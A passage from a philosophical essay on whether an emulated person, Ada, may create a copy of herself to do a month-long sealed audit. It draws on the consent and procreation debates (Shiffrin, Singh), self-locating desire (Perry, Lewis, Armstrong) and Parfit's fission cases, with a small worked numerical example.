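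In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) also applies the distinction to actual consent that looks suspicious because of how people's preferences formed.

### Gold from the sky

Ada's defender might say that all this asks too much. Nobody gets a child's consent before having one, and most people think that parents may rely on a guess that the child will be glad of it. Marsh's *Creating and Raising Humans*, a doctoral thesis in defence of procreation, observes that its permissibility once seemed obvious, and that this has changed largely because of arguments by David Benatar, Seana Shiffrin and J. David Velleman. Shiffrin's is the one that turns on consent. It appears in her article *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), and Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, examines it in detail. (Anti-natalism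 is the view that it is always, or almost always, wrong to bring people into existence.)

Shiffrin's central example is a rich man called Wealthy, who wants to share his money with the people of a nearby island. They don't need it. He can deliver it only by plane, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one of the cubes hits an islander called Unlucky and breaks Unlucky's arm.

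Unlucky may well be better off overall, since the gold could be worth far more to him than an unbroken arm. Shiffrin still thinks that Wealthy has done something wrong, or at least something that needs a better excuse. She compares him with a rescuer who can save a drowning woman only by breaking her arm. On Shiffrin's account the rescuer also causes harm, because a broken arm is a harm whatever comes with it. But he does it to spare the woman a greater harm, while Wealthy does it to give Unlucky what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, an improvement that doesn't remove or prevent any harm. Her other examples of pure benefits include an extraordinary memory and twenty more IQ points. Most of us would object to a surgeon who broke a sleeping patient's arm to provide either of those, even if the patient was pleased on waking.

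She draws from this a rule about presuming consent. If an act spares someone a greater harm, we may presume that she would agree to it unless we learn otherwise. If it harms her for the sake of a benefit, we should presume that she wouldn't. Shiffrin thinks that having children resembles Wealthy's flight more than the rescue. Four facts about birth make it hard to presume the child's consent:

- Nothing bad happens to the child if the parents do nothing.
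- The harms that come with life may be severe.
- Nobody can leave life except at great cost.
- The parents' guess doesn't rest on the features of the particular person who will live the life, because they can't know them.

Shiffrin thinks it is wrong to have children without undertaking to share or relieve the burdens they will face, but she doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong. Singh doubts that this condition helps. He thinks compensation may be good, and perhaps a duty, but he doesn't see how compensating someone later could make the original harm permissible. Ada's plan fails Shiffrin's condition badly, because Ada keeps the fee and spends the month where the copy can't reach her.

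### What copying changes

A copy, like a child, suffers no harm if nobody creates it. If Ada does the audit herself or turns the client down, no copy is left in distress. A better motive wouldn't change this. A surgeon who copies herself to treat earthquake victims prevents a great deal of harm to them, but not to the copy, who does the work. Shiffrin's rescuer, by contrast, breaks the arm of the same person he pulls out of the water.

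Severity is less straightforward. Singh lists the hardships ahead of a newborn, including infections, accidents, heartbreak and death. Ada's copy will also face whatever a long software life brings, but the dispute is about the thirty days, and Ada knows roughly how bad those are because she chose them. She could have made it a week. Parents can't arrange a childhood without illness, so Ada has much less excuse for the copy's hardships than they have for a child's. In the variant where she deletes the copy on the last day, she also chooses its death.

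A copy may be able to escape its burdens more easily than a child can escape life. Like the child, it can leave existence only by ceasing to exist, but it could leave an audit if it were free to walk out of the office on the third day and look for other work. Its position would then be quite unlike the one Shiffrin describes. Ada could have arranged this, but she signed a contract that required a sealed office.

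Copying differs from having children most in what the copier knows. Singh considers parents who say they aren't guessing blindly, because they know their genes, their income and the home the child will grow up in. He replies that siblings often want very different things and that children often don't turn out as their parents expected. Neither reply works against Ada, at least on the first morning, because the copy will wake up with her preferences.

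This may do more than remove one item from Shiffrin's list. Her rule against presuming consent to benefits is meant for cases "where we lack specific information about the individual's will". In those cases, the fact that nobody is being rescued matters partly because we can safely presume a stranger's consent only to a rescue. Ada isn't guessing about a stranger, so if her information really is specific to the copy and the terms, the rule doesn't seem to apply to her.

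Singh discusses a very similar case, in which Wealthy knows some of the islanders well enough to be very confident that they would accept the risk for the chance of the gold. Singh thinks this might reasonably affect how much we blame Wealthy and what compensation he owes, but that we might still judge the flight impermissible. Enoch similarly allows that someone who thinks the whole sport of boxing is wrong can still think a punch less wrong because the other boxer agreed to the fight. Hypothetical consent might likewise reduce a wrong without removing it. If Ada's copy keeps the fee and would certainly have taken the job, it may have only the small complaint that Ada didn't ask.

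Unlucky at least keeps the gold. Under Ada's plan, the copy has the broken arm and Ada has the gold, so it isn't even clear that the copy is being harmed for its own benefit.

Shiffrin's account of harm also suggests why it matters whether Ada or her copy keeps the fee. She thinks harm opens a gap between a person's life and her will, so that she endures her life instead of leading it, and that choosing the hardship herself can partly or even wholly close the gap. The copy remembers choosing in both cases. If it keeps the fee, it remembers wanting the money and accepting a month of ledgers in exchange, so the gap might be fairly small. If Ada keeps the fee, the copy remembers looking forward to a holiday but gets the ledgers instead, so the gap might be larger.

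### What parents can say that Ada cannot

Parents can make their case without knowing the child. Singh distinguishes subjective hypothetical consent, which is what this particular person would agree to given her own aims, from objective hypothetical consent, which is what anyone ought to agree to. Parents could appeal to the objective kind and say that life contains goods everybody has reason to want, and that any reasonable person would accept some harm to get them. We already reason this way when we tax cigarettes or make children go to school.

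Singh answers that these measures prevent harm as well as providing benefits. Children suffer without an education, and smokers suffer if they lose their health, so the measures fit Shiffrin's rule. Singh can't think of a clearly permissible case of serious harm that breaks the rule.

Rivka Weinberg's defence, which Singh also discusses, is probably the strongest. She argues that children have no right of consent, so parents may decide for them. This explains quite well why nobody thinks a mother wrongs her baby by having it vaccinated without asking. Singh replies that even if children have no such right, anyone who exposes them to serious harm needs a good enough reason. That is true, but in saying so Singh seems to concede that consent wasn't the problem. The remaining question is whether the goods of life are a good enough reason for the harms, and people can argue about that without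 predicting what anybody would agree to.

None of this helps Ada much. The copy is an adult, so if adults have a right of consent, it has one. The appeal to the goods of life applies to a copy and might justify making one. But parents can't give a child life without its hazards, whereas Ada could have given the copy the same life without assigning it the ledgers. Even if everyone ought to want to exist, that doesn't mean the copy ought to want to spend its first month on someone else's audit.

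David DeGrazia, another defender of procreation, argues that parents mostly expose their children to harms rather than impose them. Singh thinks the lack of consent is a problem either way. Ada couldn't use the distinction in any case, because she made sure the audit would happen.

The most she could get from this debate comes from an example Singh invented to test Shiffrin's rule. Tourists are asleep on a train in a rainforest. The tour leader sees an astonishing sunset that will end before he can run through the carriages, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat and bunk. The passengers wake and see it. Missing a sunset isn't a harm, so seeing it is a pure benefit, yet it would be ungracious to complain about the shock. Singh accepts that the leader may do this as long as the shock is trivial. If it might burn or scar people, the leader couldn't assume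 that they would all agree.

Singh then argues that birth is very different from waking up on the train. A newborn has no journey to resume, so the cases would be alike only if the tour leader erased each passenger's past and started her life again. But a copy does wake up mid-journey, with a past, tastes, and views about sunsets, so in this respect copying is closer to the train than to birth. Ada may therefore be able to fairly presume the consent of some copies. Suppose she can't get to a concert she has wanted to hear for years, and makes a copy who can go but must first spend ten minutes on paperwork at the door. She would have good grounds for thinking the copy would accept the paperwork.

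Thirty days alone with a ledger is much worse than a mild shock, though Singh doesn't say exactly how much hardship hypothetical consent can justify. The tour leader also wakes his passengers for their own benefit, so that they can see the sunset, whereas Ada makes her copy so that Ada herself can have the month off.

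## Why identical values can lead to opposite choices

Ada wants a month off, and so does her copy, because it has all her values. Only one of them can have it while the other does the audit. According to premise 3, a mind with Ada's values would approve of the copy's burdens even if it were the copy. But once the copy realises that it is the copy, it can object to doing the audit even though its values haven't changed since Sunday.

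### Thoughts about oneself

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief can't explain why he stopped. He stopped because he came to think "I am making a mess". Even seeing the culprit might not have been enough. If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the man for someone else, he could have correctly thought "he is making a mess" and walked faster to catch him.

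Perry concludes that we should distinguish the state a person is in from what the person believes by being in it. All the shoppers who have ever thought "I am making a mess" were in the same state, and each probably looked in their own cart, but each believed that a different person was making a mess. Perry also mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years still in the state he fell asleep in, and so falsely believes that he is a young man. Ada's copy may go through something similar in its first few seconds. If Ada's last thought before the copying was "tomorrow I start my holiday", the copy begins with the same thought, which is true of Ada but false of the copy.

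Wants work in much the same way. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, treats a desire as a relation between a person and a property the person wants to have, such as being healthy. He discusses W. V. Quine's puzzle about a cat chased by a dog. The cat wants to be on a roof and fears being in the dog's jaws. If a world contains two cats exactly like him, one safe on the roof and the other caught by the dog, we can't tell whether he wants that world until we know which cat he would be. Quine considered solving this by marking a position in each world. The cat then wants the world with the mark on the roof and fears the same world with the mark in the jaws. Ada's plan would produce a world of this kind, with one Ada resting and another at the ledgers. Ada can like that world from her position and the copy can dislike it from its own, even though they agree on every fact and have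 the same tastes.

Perry and Lewis would describe this disagreement differently. If we extend Perry's account from beliefs to wants, "I want to rest" has the same meaning for Ada and the copy but a different object for each. Ada wants Ada to rest, and the copy wants the copy to rest. On Lewis's account, they want the same thing, the property of resting, but under the plan only Ada will have it. Lewis thinks Perry's account works as well as his own but is needlessly complicated.

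Ada's case doesn't depend on which of them is right, but the difference helps show what is wrong with the step to premise 3. "The same values" could mean values that are psychologically alike, or it could mean wanting the same outcomes. A faithful copy has the same values in the first sense, but they may favour different outcomes. In the second sense, premise 3 would be quite plausible, but copying somebody doesn't guarantee that the copy will want the same outcomes. The argument needs the first sense in premise 1 and the second in premise 3.

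Some philosophers doubt that thoughts about oneself raise any special problem for theories of belief. The objection to premise 3 applies even if they are right, because the two passengers who each want the last seat on the train are in conflict however a theorist classifies their wishes.

### Self-regarding and impartial values

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), Stuart Armstrong applies the point directly to copies. He imagines two nationalists in different places who both believe "my country right or wrong". They may want opposite things even though they share the slogan. If each replaced "my country" with its name, they would no longer even seem to agree.

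A comment under Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares self-regarding values to a number that a program stores to locate data on a disk. If someone moves the number to another computer, it will lead to whatever data is at that position there. Similarly, Ada's wish to be comfortable is about Ada, but the same wish in her copy is about the copy. An impartial value, such as her wish for honest accounts, is about the same accounts in both minds.

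Lewis describes a crusader who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery and a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. The crusader and a copy can campaign together, but the snob and a copy may end up bidding against each other for the same house. Most people are a bit of both, so an original's approval is a good guide to what the copy thinks of some things and a poor guide to others. Ada can safely assume that her copy will want the accounts to be honest, but not that it will want to be the one who checks them.

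A person can also disagree with himself from one day to the next. Lewis describes his relief at the thought that he would be done with graduate admissions by the following Wednesday evening. On Wednesday evening, he sits contentedly by the fire. A few days earlier, he has the same tastes and knows the same dates, but he is discontented because he is still reading applications. Unlike Ada's copy, who won't get Ada's holiday, the earlier Lewis will get to sit by the fire.

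### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the gap between Ada and her copy can be. They are purely illustrative.

Suppose a task imposes a burden *b* of 10 units of hardship on whoever does it. Ada and her copy both value the result at *v*. Each also cares about the other's hardship, but only a fifth as much as her own, so the weight *w* is 0.2. Not doing the task scores 0.

If the copy does the task, Ada's score is *v* − 0.2 × 10, or *v* − 2, so she approves whenever *v* is more than 2. The copy's score is *v* − 10, so it accepts only when *v* is more than 10.

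| Value of the result (*v*) | Ada's score | The copy's score | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −9 | Neither |
| 6 | 4 | −4 | Only Ada |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | Both |

When *v* is 6, Ada scores 4 and the copy scores −4. The copy is as generous as Ada, and each would be happy for the other to do the task. If they changed places and Ada did it, the copy would score 4 and Ada would score −4.

The original approves and the copy does not whenever *v* lies between *w* × *b* and *b*. More concern for the other narrows this range. With a weight of 0.5 it runs from 5 to 10, and with a weight of 0.9 it runs from 9 to 10. A heavier burden widens the range. If *b* is 30 and *w* is still 0.2, it runs from 6 to 30. The original's approval is therefore least informative about the worst jobs, where knowing the copy's view would be most useful. When *v* is above the range, both approve, which may well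 be true of the surgeon who copies herself to treat earthquake victims.

At a weight of 1, Ada cares as much about her copy as about herself, and the gap closes completely because she becomes stricter. The copy still accepts the task only if *v* is more than 10, and Ada now approves it only under the same condition. If *v* is 6, she would turn the client down.

The example also suggests that Ada has been asking herself the wrong question. She gets *v* − 2 if she asks whether she is happy for the copy to do the task, but *v* − 10, the same as the copy's score, if she asks whether she would do it herself for the same result. Her own audit last year was good evidence because she was the one who had to do the work she accepted.

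So far Ada and her copy have valued the result equally, which makes sense if the result is honest accounts. In the actual plan, much of the result is Ada's fee and her month off. Suppose the honest accounts are worth 1 to each of them, and the fee and holiday together are worth 8 to Ada. Ada's score is now 1 + 8 − 2 = 7. The copy gives Ada's gains a fifth of the weight Ada does, so its score is 1 + 1.6 − 10 = −7.4. The gap between them has grown from 8 points to 14.4.

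This arithmetic leaves some things out, including fairness. Even if a task scores 2 for a copy, the copy might refuse it because nobody asked, or because the other mind gets all the money. That would make premise 3 less reliable than it appears from the numbers.

### Copies that want the same thing

Armstrong's paper is about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and wipe her memory in between. He points out that the Monday version of her wouldn't obviously give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday version could have three. If she valued each of the Tuesday version's chocolates at 0.2 times her own, she would keep hers, because the three together would be worth only 0.6 of a chocolate to her. She would have to value each one at more than a third of her own to give hers up.

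Armstrong then describes several kinds of Sleeping Beauty. The selfish kind thinks "everything to me!", so two versions of her each want the gain for themselves. The others have the same preferences as their copies. One is a utilitarian, who values everyone's wellbeing as much as her own. Another is devoted to a single cause, such as shareholder value or the arrival of the Messiah, and regards her own life and pleasure as completely secondary.

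Bostrom and Shulman make a similar observation about artificial minds. They write that AIs with non-indexical goals, meaning goals that don't refer to whoever holds them, "can simply be copied", which produces a population of identically motivated agents. The copies would also provide a lot of data for predicting one another's behavior. Premise 3 is very plausible for minds like these, because if the original approves of a burden for the sake of the goal, so will the copy that has to bear it.

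However, the utilitarian and the devotee agree with their copies for different reasons. The utilitarian counts 10 units of hardship as 10, whoever suffers them, so she approves of the task only if the result is worth more than that. The devotee barely counts hardship, so she and her copy would approve even if the result were worth only 1. A utilitarian's approval is therefore at least some evidence that the work is worth the hardship, while a devotee's approval is almost none.

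Shulman's superorganisms, groups of copies who sacrifice themselves for shared aims, are an extreme case. He imagines a war in which the side that strikes first can destroy the other but loses 90% of its own members in the retaliation. Self-concerned people would consider that a disaster, but Shulman thinks a superorganism might consider it no worse than its daily deletions, because it could soon replace the dead using the spoils of war. Bostrom and Shulman add that the law may have trouble deterring such groups, since threatening to punish an individual would mean little to their members. They suggest that penalties might have to target the groups' goals or the people who created them.

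An ordinary emulation might care about both of its successors before the copying and still produce copies who care only about themselves. Another comment under Dai's post gives the example of an egoist who is about to make a copy. Afterwards, one of the two will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, the egoist expects to continue as both, so it wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other. But the chooser will also be an egoist, so it will take the one unit for itself.

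Dai considers a design for a selfish mind that would behave like this. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. If people were like that, Ada's copy would stop caring about Ada as soon as it saw the sealed office. Dai offers this as one of three possible accounts of selfishness and thinks each has problems, so he doesn't claim that people are built this way.

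Shulman's solution was that an original who cares equally about two descendants would want each to care about the other as much as about itself. In the egoist's case less would be enough, because a chooser who cares more than half as much about the other as about itself would give up one unit so that the other could gain two. The original would still have to find such copies or alter them, and altering a mind so that it accepts a burden raises further problems.

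### Whether a willing copy can be wronged

Suppose Ada is a devotee whose cause is honest accounts. Her copy finds thirty days alone with the ledgers as lonely and boring as anyone would, but it thinks the month was well spent and would gladly do another. Nobody has altered it to feel this way. Premise 3 is true, and the copy has the sort of deep commitment that Enoch thinks we can respect through hypothetical consent. Stopping the work for the copy's own good would override what it cares about most.

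But the copy may approve of every hour and still be miserable, because a mind's values and its welfare are different things. Bostrom and Shulman think creators are obliged to consider the welfare of any AI with moral status. They also advise against making miserable minds, especially to guard against cases where someone has engineered the mind's approval. That worry doesn't apply to Ada's copy, so here the reason to follow the advice has to be the misery itself.

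Misery is a good reason not to make the copy, or to shorten the month. It is less clear that putting the copy through a miserable month wrongs it. If a man spends his weekends restoring a church organ in an unheated building, the cold is bad for him, and the parish ought to buy a heater. But if he knows about the cold, can go home whenever he likes and keeps coming back, the parish hardly wrongs him by accepting his help. It would wrong him if it locked the door, even if he had no plans to leave.

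People can also have claims that they don't care about. A hermit who is indifferent to his possessions is still the victim of theft if someone takes his coat without asking, even if he might well have given it away. A copy that cares only about honest accounts may be indifferent to its wages and its freedom, and presumably still has a claim to both. Its impartial values make it almost certain that it would waive those claims, but that doesn't mean it already has. From Monday Ada can ask the copy, and if it agrees with the office door open, she has its actual consent and no longer needs to predict it.

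Devotion can also lead to unfairness. Suppose a charity has two equally capable workers, and the manager gives every extra shift to the one who never refuses. She would approve of each shift if asked, but many people would still think the manager is taking advantage of her. Perhaps she has no complaint if she truly doesn't mind how the charity divides the work.

Being wholly impartial wouldn't help Ada much, because she would then have no reason to prefer that the copy do the ledgers while she rests. She might say that a rest will make her more useful to the cause, but it would do the same for the copy. If Ada regularly takes the holidays and gives her copies the audits, she probably isn't impartial, and in that case her copies aren't either.

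### What people expect to do for their copies

Nobody can yet test how much weight real people would give to a copy's hardship, but some people have guessed how they would respond. In one online discussion, a reader planned to sign a contract immediately after waking as a copy, promising to hand over their life savings if they failed to be altruistic towards other copies who had signed. Another wanted to value every copy equally but expected the feeling to fade, because someone who makes a sacrifice for a copy remembers the sacrifice and never experiences the benefit. This reader thought copies might fairly soon matter about as much as close friends. A third regarded a copy as a separate person, whom he would sometimes help as a friend and sometimes hinder as a competitor. A fourth expected to care about both successors before being copied, but thought each would stop caring about the other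 as soon as they separated.

In the worked example's terms, these readers expect weights ranging from 1 down to about 0, and the fourth expects to go from 1 to about 0 overnight. The discussion leader guessed that copies would largely agree about politics but that each would still want the money. The nearest available comparison is identical twins and close relatives, who are unusually altruistic towards each other but far from completely so.

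These remarks are weak evidence because they come from a handful of people who enjoy such questions and have never met a copy of themselves, and people can misjudge how generous they would be. The readers were also mostly imagining a copy as an equal to cooperate or compete with. Nobody asked them whether they would spend thirty days on ledgers so that a copy could have a holiday, or send a copy to do the work instead.

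Copies might also help each other without caring about each other. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, imagines making 19 copies of an emulation and having them all play a donation game, in which players can give something up so that others gain. Minds that separated recently tend to reason alike, so each may conclude that if she gives, the others will too, and that she will come out ahead. Oesterheld thinks emulations might learn to reason this way, though he allows that it may not matter much in practice. This reasoning doesn't help with the audit. The players in the donation game are all in the same position, whereas Ada has already started her holiday, and the copy can't get her to do any ledgers by doing them itself.

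Oesterheld also draws on Hanson's *The Age of Em* to predict what emulations would value. Like Hanson, he expects them to feel some responsibility for the decision to create them, and so to be less likely to resent it. In a competitive economy, emulations who refused to make short-lived copies would lose out to those who were willing. Those who remained might come to think that the family of copies matters more morally than any one member, much as some people care about preserving a species at the expense of individual animals.

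These are forecasts, and Oesterheld says that such arguments should change anyone's probabilities by a few percentage points at most. If the forecasts are right, premise 3 would be more reliable for the emulations who come to dominate such an economy, because competition would have removed many of the reluctant ones. Ada hasn't been through that selection, so the forecasts are little evidence of what her copy will think on Monday. Oesterheld also doesn't rule out resentment, and mentions that Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* opens with a newly made copy who resents existing.

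## Agreeing before the copy is made, without knowing which one you will be

On Monday morning Ada and her copy want opposite things, because each knows which of them has the ledgers. On Sunday afternoon there is only one person. She signs the contract, and both minds that wake up the next day remember signing it. This gives Ada's defender a way around premise 3. Instead of predicting what the copy would say, the defender can claim that it has already said yes, since its past includes Sunday afternoon just as much as Ada's does. If Ada signed expecting an even chance of waking up in the sealed office, the defender can add that she took a fair gamble, which the copy happened to lose.

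### Parfit's divided man

Whether the copy inherits Ada's consent depends on how one person is related to two successors. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagines that surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. It would be strange to say that he has died. He would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, so transplanting the second half as well should not kill him. He can't have survived as only one of them, because nothing makes him that one rather than the other. And if he is both of them, one man is identical with two people who may live far apart.

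Parfit's solution is that psychological continuity (of memories, intentions and character) matters in survival, rather than identity, and the divided man has this continuity with both successors. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to a man who hears of a drug that doubles his years of life and believes that taking it will kill him. Division also gives the divided man extra years, but the two successors live their years at the same time.

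Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a harder case, the Branch-Line Case, in which one of the two successors fares much worse. A traveller regularly goes to Mars by teletransporter. One day a new scanner builds his replica there without destroying him, but he learns that it has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. Over a video link, the replica consoles him a little by promising to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit argues that the traveller should still regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival. In the variant where Ada deletes her copy, the copy is in the traveller's position. Parfit's argument doesn't make the copy's month of ledgers any more pleasant, but if he is right, the deletion may be less bad for the copy than it looks. However, Ada will by then have had a month of her own that the copy knows nothing about.

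Parfit's theory does offer some support for inherited consent. People can ordinarily intend only their own actions, but the man who is about to divide can form something very like an intention for his successors, which Parfit calls a q-intention. He might q-intend, as one successor, to carry on with his career and, as the other, to try something new, and they will do these things because he formed the intention. Parfit thinks there could be q-promises as well. On Sunday, Ada could q-promise, as the one in the office, to do the audit. The copy's connection to that promise would be much closer than Tom's connection to anything his sister says, however alike the siblings are.

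But Parfit adds in a footnote that if the man is torn between duty and desire, he can't settle the matter by q-intending to do his duty as one successor and what he likes as the other, because the successor with the duty will face the same dilemma. This is a problem for Ada, who is making a copy because she wants the audit done but doesn't want to do it herself. Her copy will inherit her reluctance along with her agreement to the plan.

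If Sunday's signature belongs equally to both successors, then presumably so do Ada's savings, and it is hard to see why the copy should inherit her commitments but not her money. Chalmers notices a version of this problem when he writes that if Dave survives uploading as both BioDave and DigiDave, it raises uncomfortable questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights. Ada's defender can reply that she agreed on Sunday to divide the property as well as the work. That would be consistent, but it means that the copy loses both its money and a month of its time to the other person who signed.

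Even if the copy inherits Ada's consent, it inherits only what she agreed to before the copying. Psychological continuity, as Parfit uses the term, only follows one direction in time, so neither branch is continuous with the other. If the client asks on Wednesday for another ten days, the Ada on holiday can't accept on the copy's behalf, because she is not part of its past. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions imply that the relation holds across the branches too. In that case Ada might have some say over the copy's month, but only as much as the copy has over hers.

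Parfit also describes a case in which dividing the work seems harmless. A student near the end of a maths exam can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. He sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he has each half try one, then reunites his mind and writes up the better result. The half that gets the longer calculation has no complaint, because the student remembers both calculations afterwards and gets the marks. If Ada could merge with her copy at the end of the month, she would remember the ledgers as well as the holiday, and her decision on Sunday would be much like an ordinary decision to take on dull work. Parfit thinks it stops making sense to speak of one person when the halves stay apart and develop differently, as Ada and her copy do.

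### Lewis's two people

David Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters in survival. He proposed that there were two people all along, who shared a body and a mind until the division, much as two bus routes can share streets before they separate. He defends this view against Parfit in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983).

At first sight this is exactly what Ada's defender needs. If Lewis is right, the person who will spend the month in the office already existed on Sunday and signed the contract, so she gave actual consent and doesn't need to inherit anybody else's. (She also rather stops being a copy, since she is as old as Ada.)

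It is hard to say what Ada could have agreed to before the division. Lewis points out that one mind then does the thinking for both people, so it can't want one thing for one of them and something else for the other. If they know that the division is coming, neither can have the ordinary wish that she herself should survive. They can share only a plural wish, which Lewis says may be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Wishes about a holiday would presumably work the same way. Ada's plan satisfies the wish that at least one of them should rest, but not the wish that both should. The one who is going to the office couldn't have wanted the rest for herself or objected to being the one who misses it. The agreement may bind them both, but nobody could have argued for either one's separate interests when it was made.

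Lewis thinks that if one of them survives, the weak wish is satisfied for both. Parfit objects in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that, for the one who dies early, the wrong person has survived. The mind in the office could object in the same way if told on the tenth day that one of them was enjoying itself.

Parfit also finds it odd to count an ordinary person as two only because of what will happen later. He compares it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Counting this way is particularly awkward for a contract. Whether one person or two signed would depend on whether the server works on Sunday night and the copying takes place, although the signing is the same in every detail.

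Lewis borrows an example from a novel by Justin Leiber that bears on the variant in which Ada deletes the copy. A company insures its customers by recording their minds from time to time and playing the latest recording into a new body if they die in an accident. Lewis thinks anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this mostly has the weak wish to survive. Ada may well be such a person, but she could be glad to have a backup without agreeing to the accident.

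### An even chance of the ledgers

In Christopher Nolan's film *The Prestige* (2006), the magician Robert Angier owns a machine that produces a second Angier some distance away. When he performs, one of the two falls through a trapdoor into a locked tank of water and drowns, while the other appears elsewhere in the theatre and takes the applause. Angier says it took courage to get into the machine every night, because he didn't know which one he would be.

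If Ada thinks about her copying in the same way, the worked example has a different result. The task is again a burden of 10 for the one who does it and 2 for the one who rests, so with an even chance of being either, Ada's expected burden is 6. If the result is worth 8 to each of them, Ada accepts on Sunday because she expects a net gain of 2. On Monday, the one who wakes up in the office has a net loss of 2 (8 − 10 = −2) and would prefer that nobody did the task.

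More generally, if *p* is the chance that she will wake up in the office, Ada accepts when the result is worth more than 2 + 8*p*. This threshold is 2 if she is certain to rest, 6 if the chance is even and 10 if she is certain to work. An even chance therefore halves the range in which she approves and the copy doesn't, from 2–10 to 6–10.

The actual plan had worse terms, with scores of 7 for Ada and −7.4 for the copy, an average of −0.2. If Ada really thought she had an even chance of ending up in the office, she would turn the client down, though only just. If she signs anyway, and these numbers are roughly right, she probably expects to be the one on holiday.

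Ada may have nothing to be unsure about. She knows on Sunday that one mind will wake up in the office and one at home, and she knows what each will do for the next thirty days. Angier likewise knows that one man will drown in the tank and another will take the bow across the theatre. If he stays where his body stays, then whoever steps into the machine is certain to drown. If the machine moves him across the theatre, he is certain to take the bow, and the man in the tank is somebody new. Neither account gives him an even chance. He can't learn the odds from past performances either, because the man who takes the bow on the last night will remember only successes, whatever the odds were. An Ada who had made a copy every month for a year would likewise remember twelve holidays and no audits.

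The uncertainty makes sense after the copying. When both minds have woken up but haven't yet opened their eyes, neither can tell from memory where it is. Adam Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004) that someone who learns he has a perfect duplicate in the same state of mind should think he is equally likely to be either one. But Ada signed the contract on Sunday, when there was only one mind and it knew where it was.

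One way to make sense of uncertainty on Sunday is to suppose that personal identity is a further fact, beyond any continuity of memory and character. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, calls this the Simple View and thinks it is false. If it is true, there is a fact about where Ada will wake up, and she may not know it. This makes the gamble real but undermines the claim about inherited consent, because if Ada wakes up at home, the mind in the office is a new person who has never agreed to anything.

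Parfit's own view has the opposite problem. If there is no further fact, Ada has nothing left to be uncertain about. Hilary Greaves reached a similar conclusion in a 2004 paper about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which people constantly branch. She argues that someone about to branch shouldn't feel uncertain, but should care about all her successors. If we apply this to Ada, the two halves in the calculation measure how much she cares about each successor, not her odds of becoming either one. The arithmetic is unchanged, but nobody took a risk or lost a draw. Ada is like a mother who loves her two children equally and gives one of them all of an unpleasant chore. She may have good reasons, but she can't tell that child they had a chance of avoiding it.

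Lewis's account might allow for both the consent and the gamble. If two people share Ada's mind on Sunday, perhaps each can wonder which of them she is. Simon Saunders and David Wallace argue similarly in *Branching and Uncertainty* (2008) that people in a branching world can't say in advance which branch is theirs. However, Lewis himself holds that when two people share a thought, "me" can't refer to a different person for each of them, because there is only one thought. The question "Which of them am I?" appears to have the same problem.

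It may be right for Ada to dread the copy's month as if it were her own. She might reply that none of this matters to her, since she will survive whatever happens to the copy. But *Persons in Prospect* distinguishes why someone should want to survive from why she should have a first-personal concern for whoever survives, two questions that people tend to confuse.

### Whether the loser has to accept the result

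Suppose two hikers draw straws to decide who will walk back to the car in the rain. The one who draws the short straw has little to complain about, because she could have refused to draw and might have won. If she now won't go, her friend can fairly reproach her, but he may not push her out of the door.

Ada's copy may not have been in the hiker's position. The contract assigns the audit to the copy, so no draw takes place. If the copy's existence began on Sunday night, only the Ada who got the holiday could have declined. When a man enters his neighbour in a raffle whose losers owe a month's work, good odds don't oblige a neighbour who loses to do the work. The result is different if Sunday's Ada is equally the past of both minds, because then the copy could have declined that afternoon, before the copying.

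Ada could avoid the dispute by holding a real draw. She could start both minds in identical rooms, tell neither where it is, ask each whether it accepts an even chance of the office, and then toss a coin. The uncertainty would be ordinary, and either mind could refuse. When the result is worth 8, both should accept, for the same reason Ada did. The loser would still score −2, but it would have agreed to the risk itself, after it began to exist. This would be less convenient for Ada, because she couldn't reserve her savings and friends for one mind in advance. If either mind refused, nobody would do the audit, and there would still be two people with her past.

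### How far anyone can bind a later self

Losing a fair draw gives the copy a reason to do the ledgers, but whether anyone may keep it in the office if it changes its mind is a separate question. If the copy has inherited only Ada's consent, it can withdraw that consent, so a defender of keeping it there needs something more like a promise.

Parfit doubts that people can always make promises on behalf of their later selves. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, because I can promise to help other people, but if I promise that all *my* later selves will help you, it is plausible that I can bind only my present self. He has in mind cases in which memory and character have changed a good deal since the promise. On Monday morning the copy is about as closely connected to Sunday's Ada as anyone is to who they were the day before, so it can't disown what she agreed to on those grounds.

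People sometimes authorise others to hold them to a decision. Parfit (2002) mentions patients who, before anaesthetics were discovered, freely and rationally consented in advance to being coerced during surgery. In his earlier paper, he imagines asking a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The friend may later refuse him because addiction clouds his judgment. Parfit writes that when nothing clouds a person's judgment, most of us believe he can always release others from their commitments to him. He thinks a Russian nobleman who loses his youthful ideals may be an exception.

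A month of isolation might well cloud the copy's judgment. But a copy that calmly concludes on the third morning that the work isn't worth it is not much like a patient screaming during surgery. The patient also benefits from the operation. Holding down one man so that a surgeon could cure another would require a different justification, even if both men had identical memories of agreeing to it.

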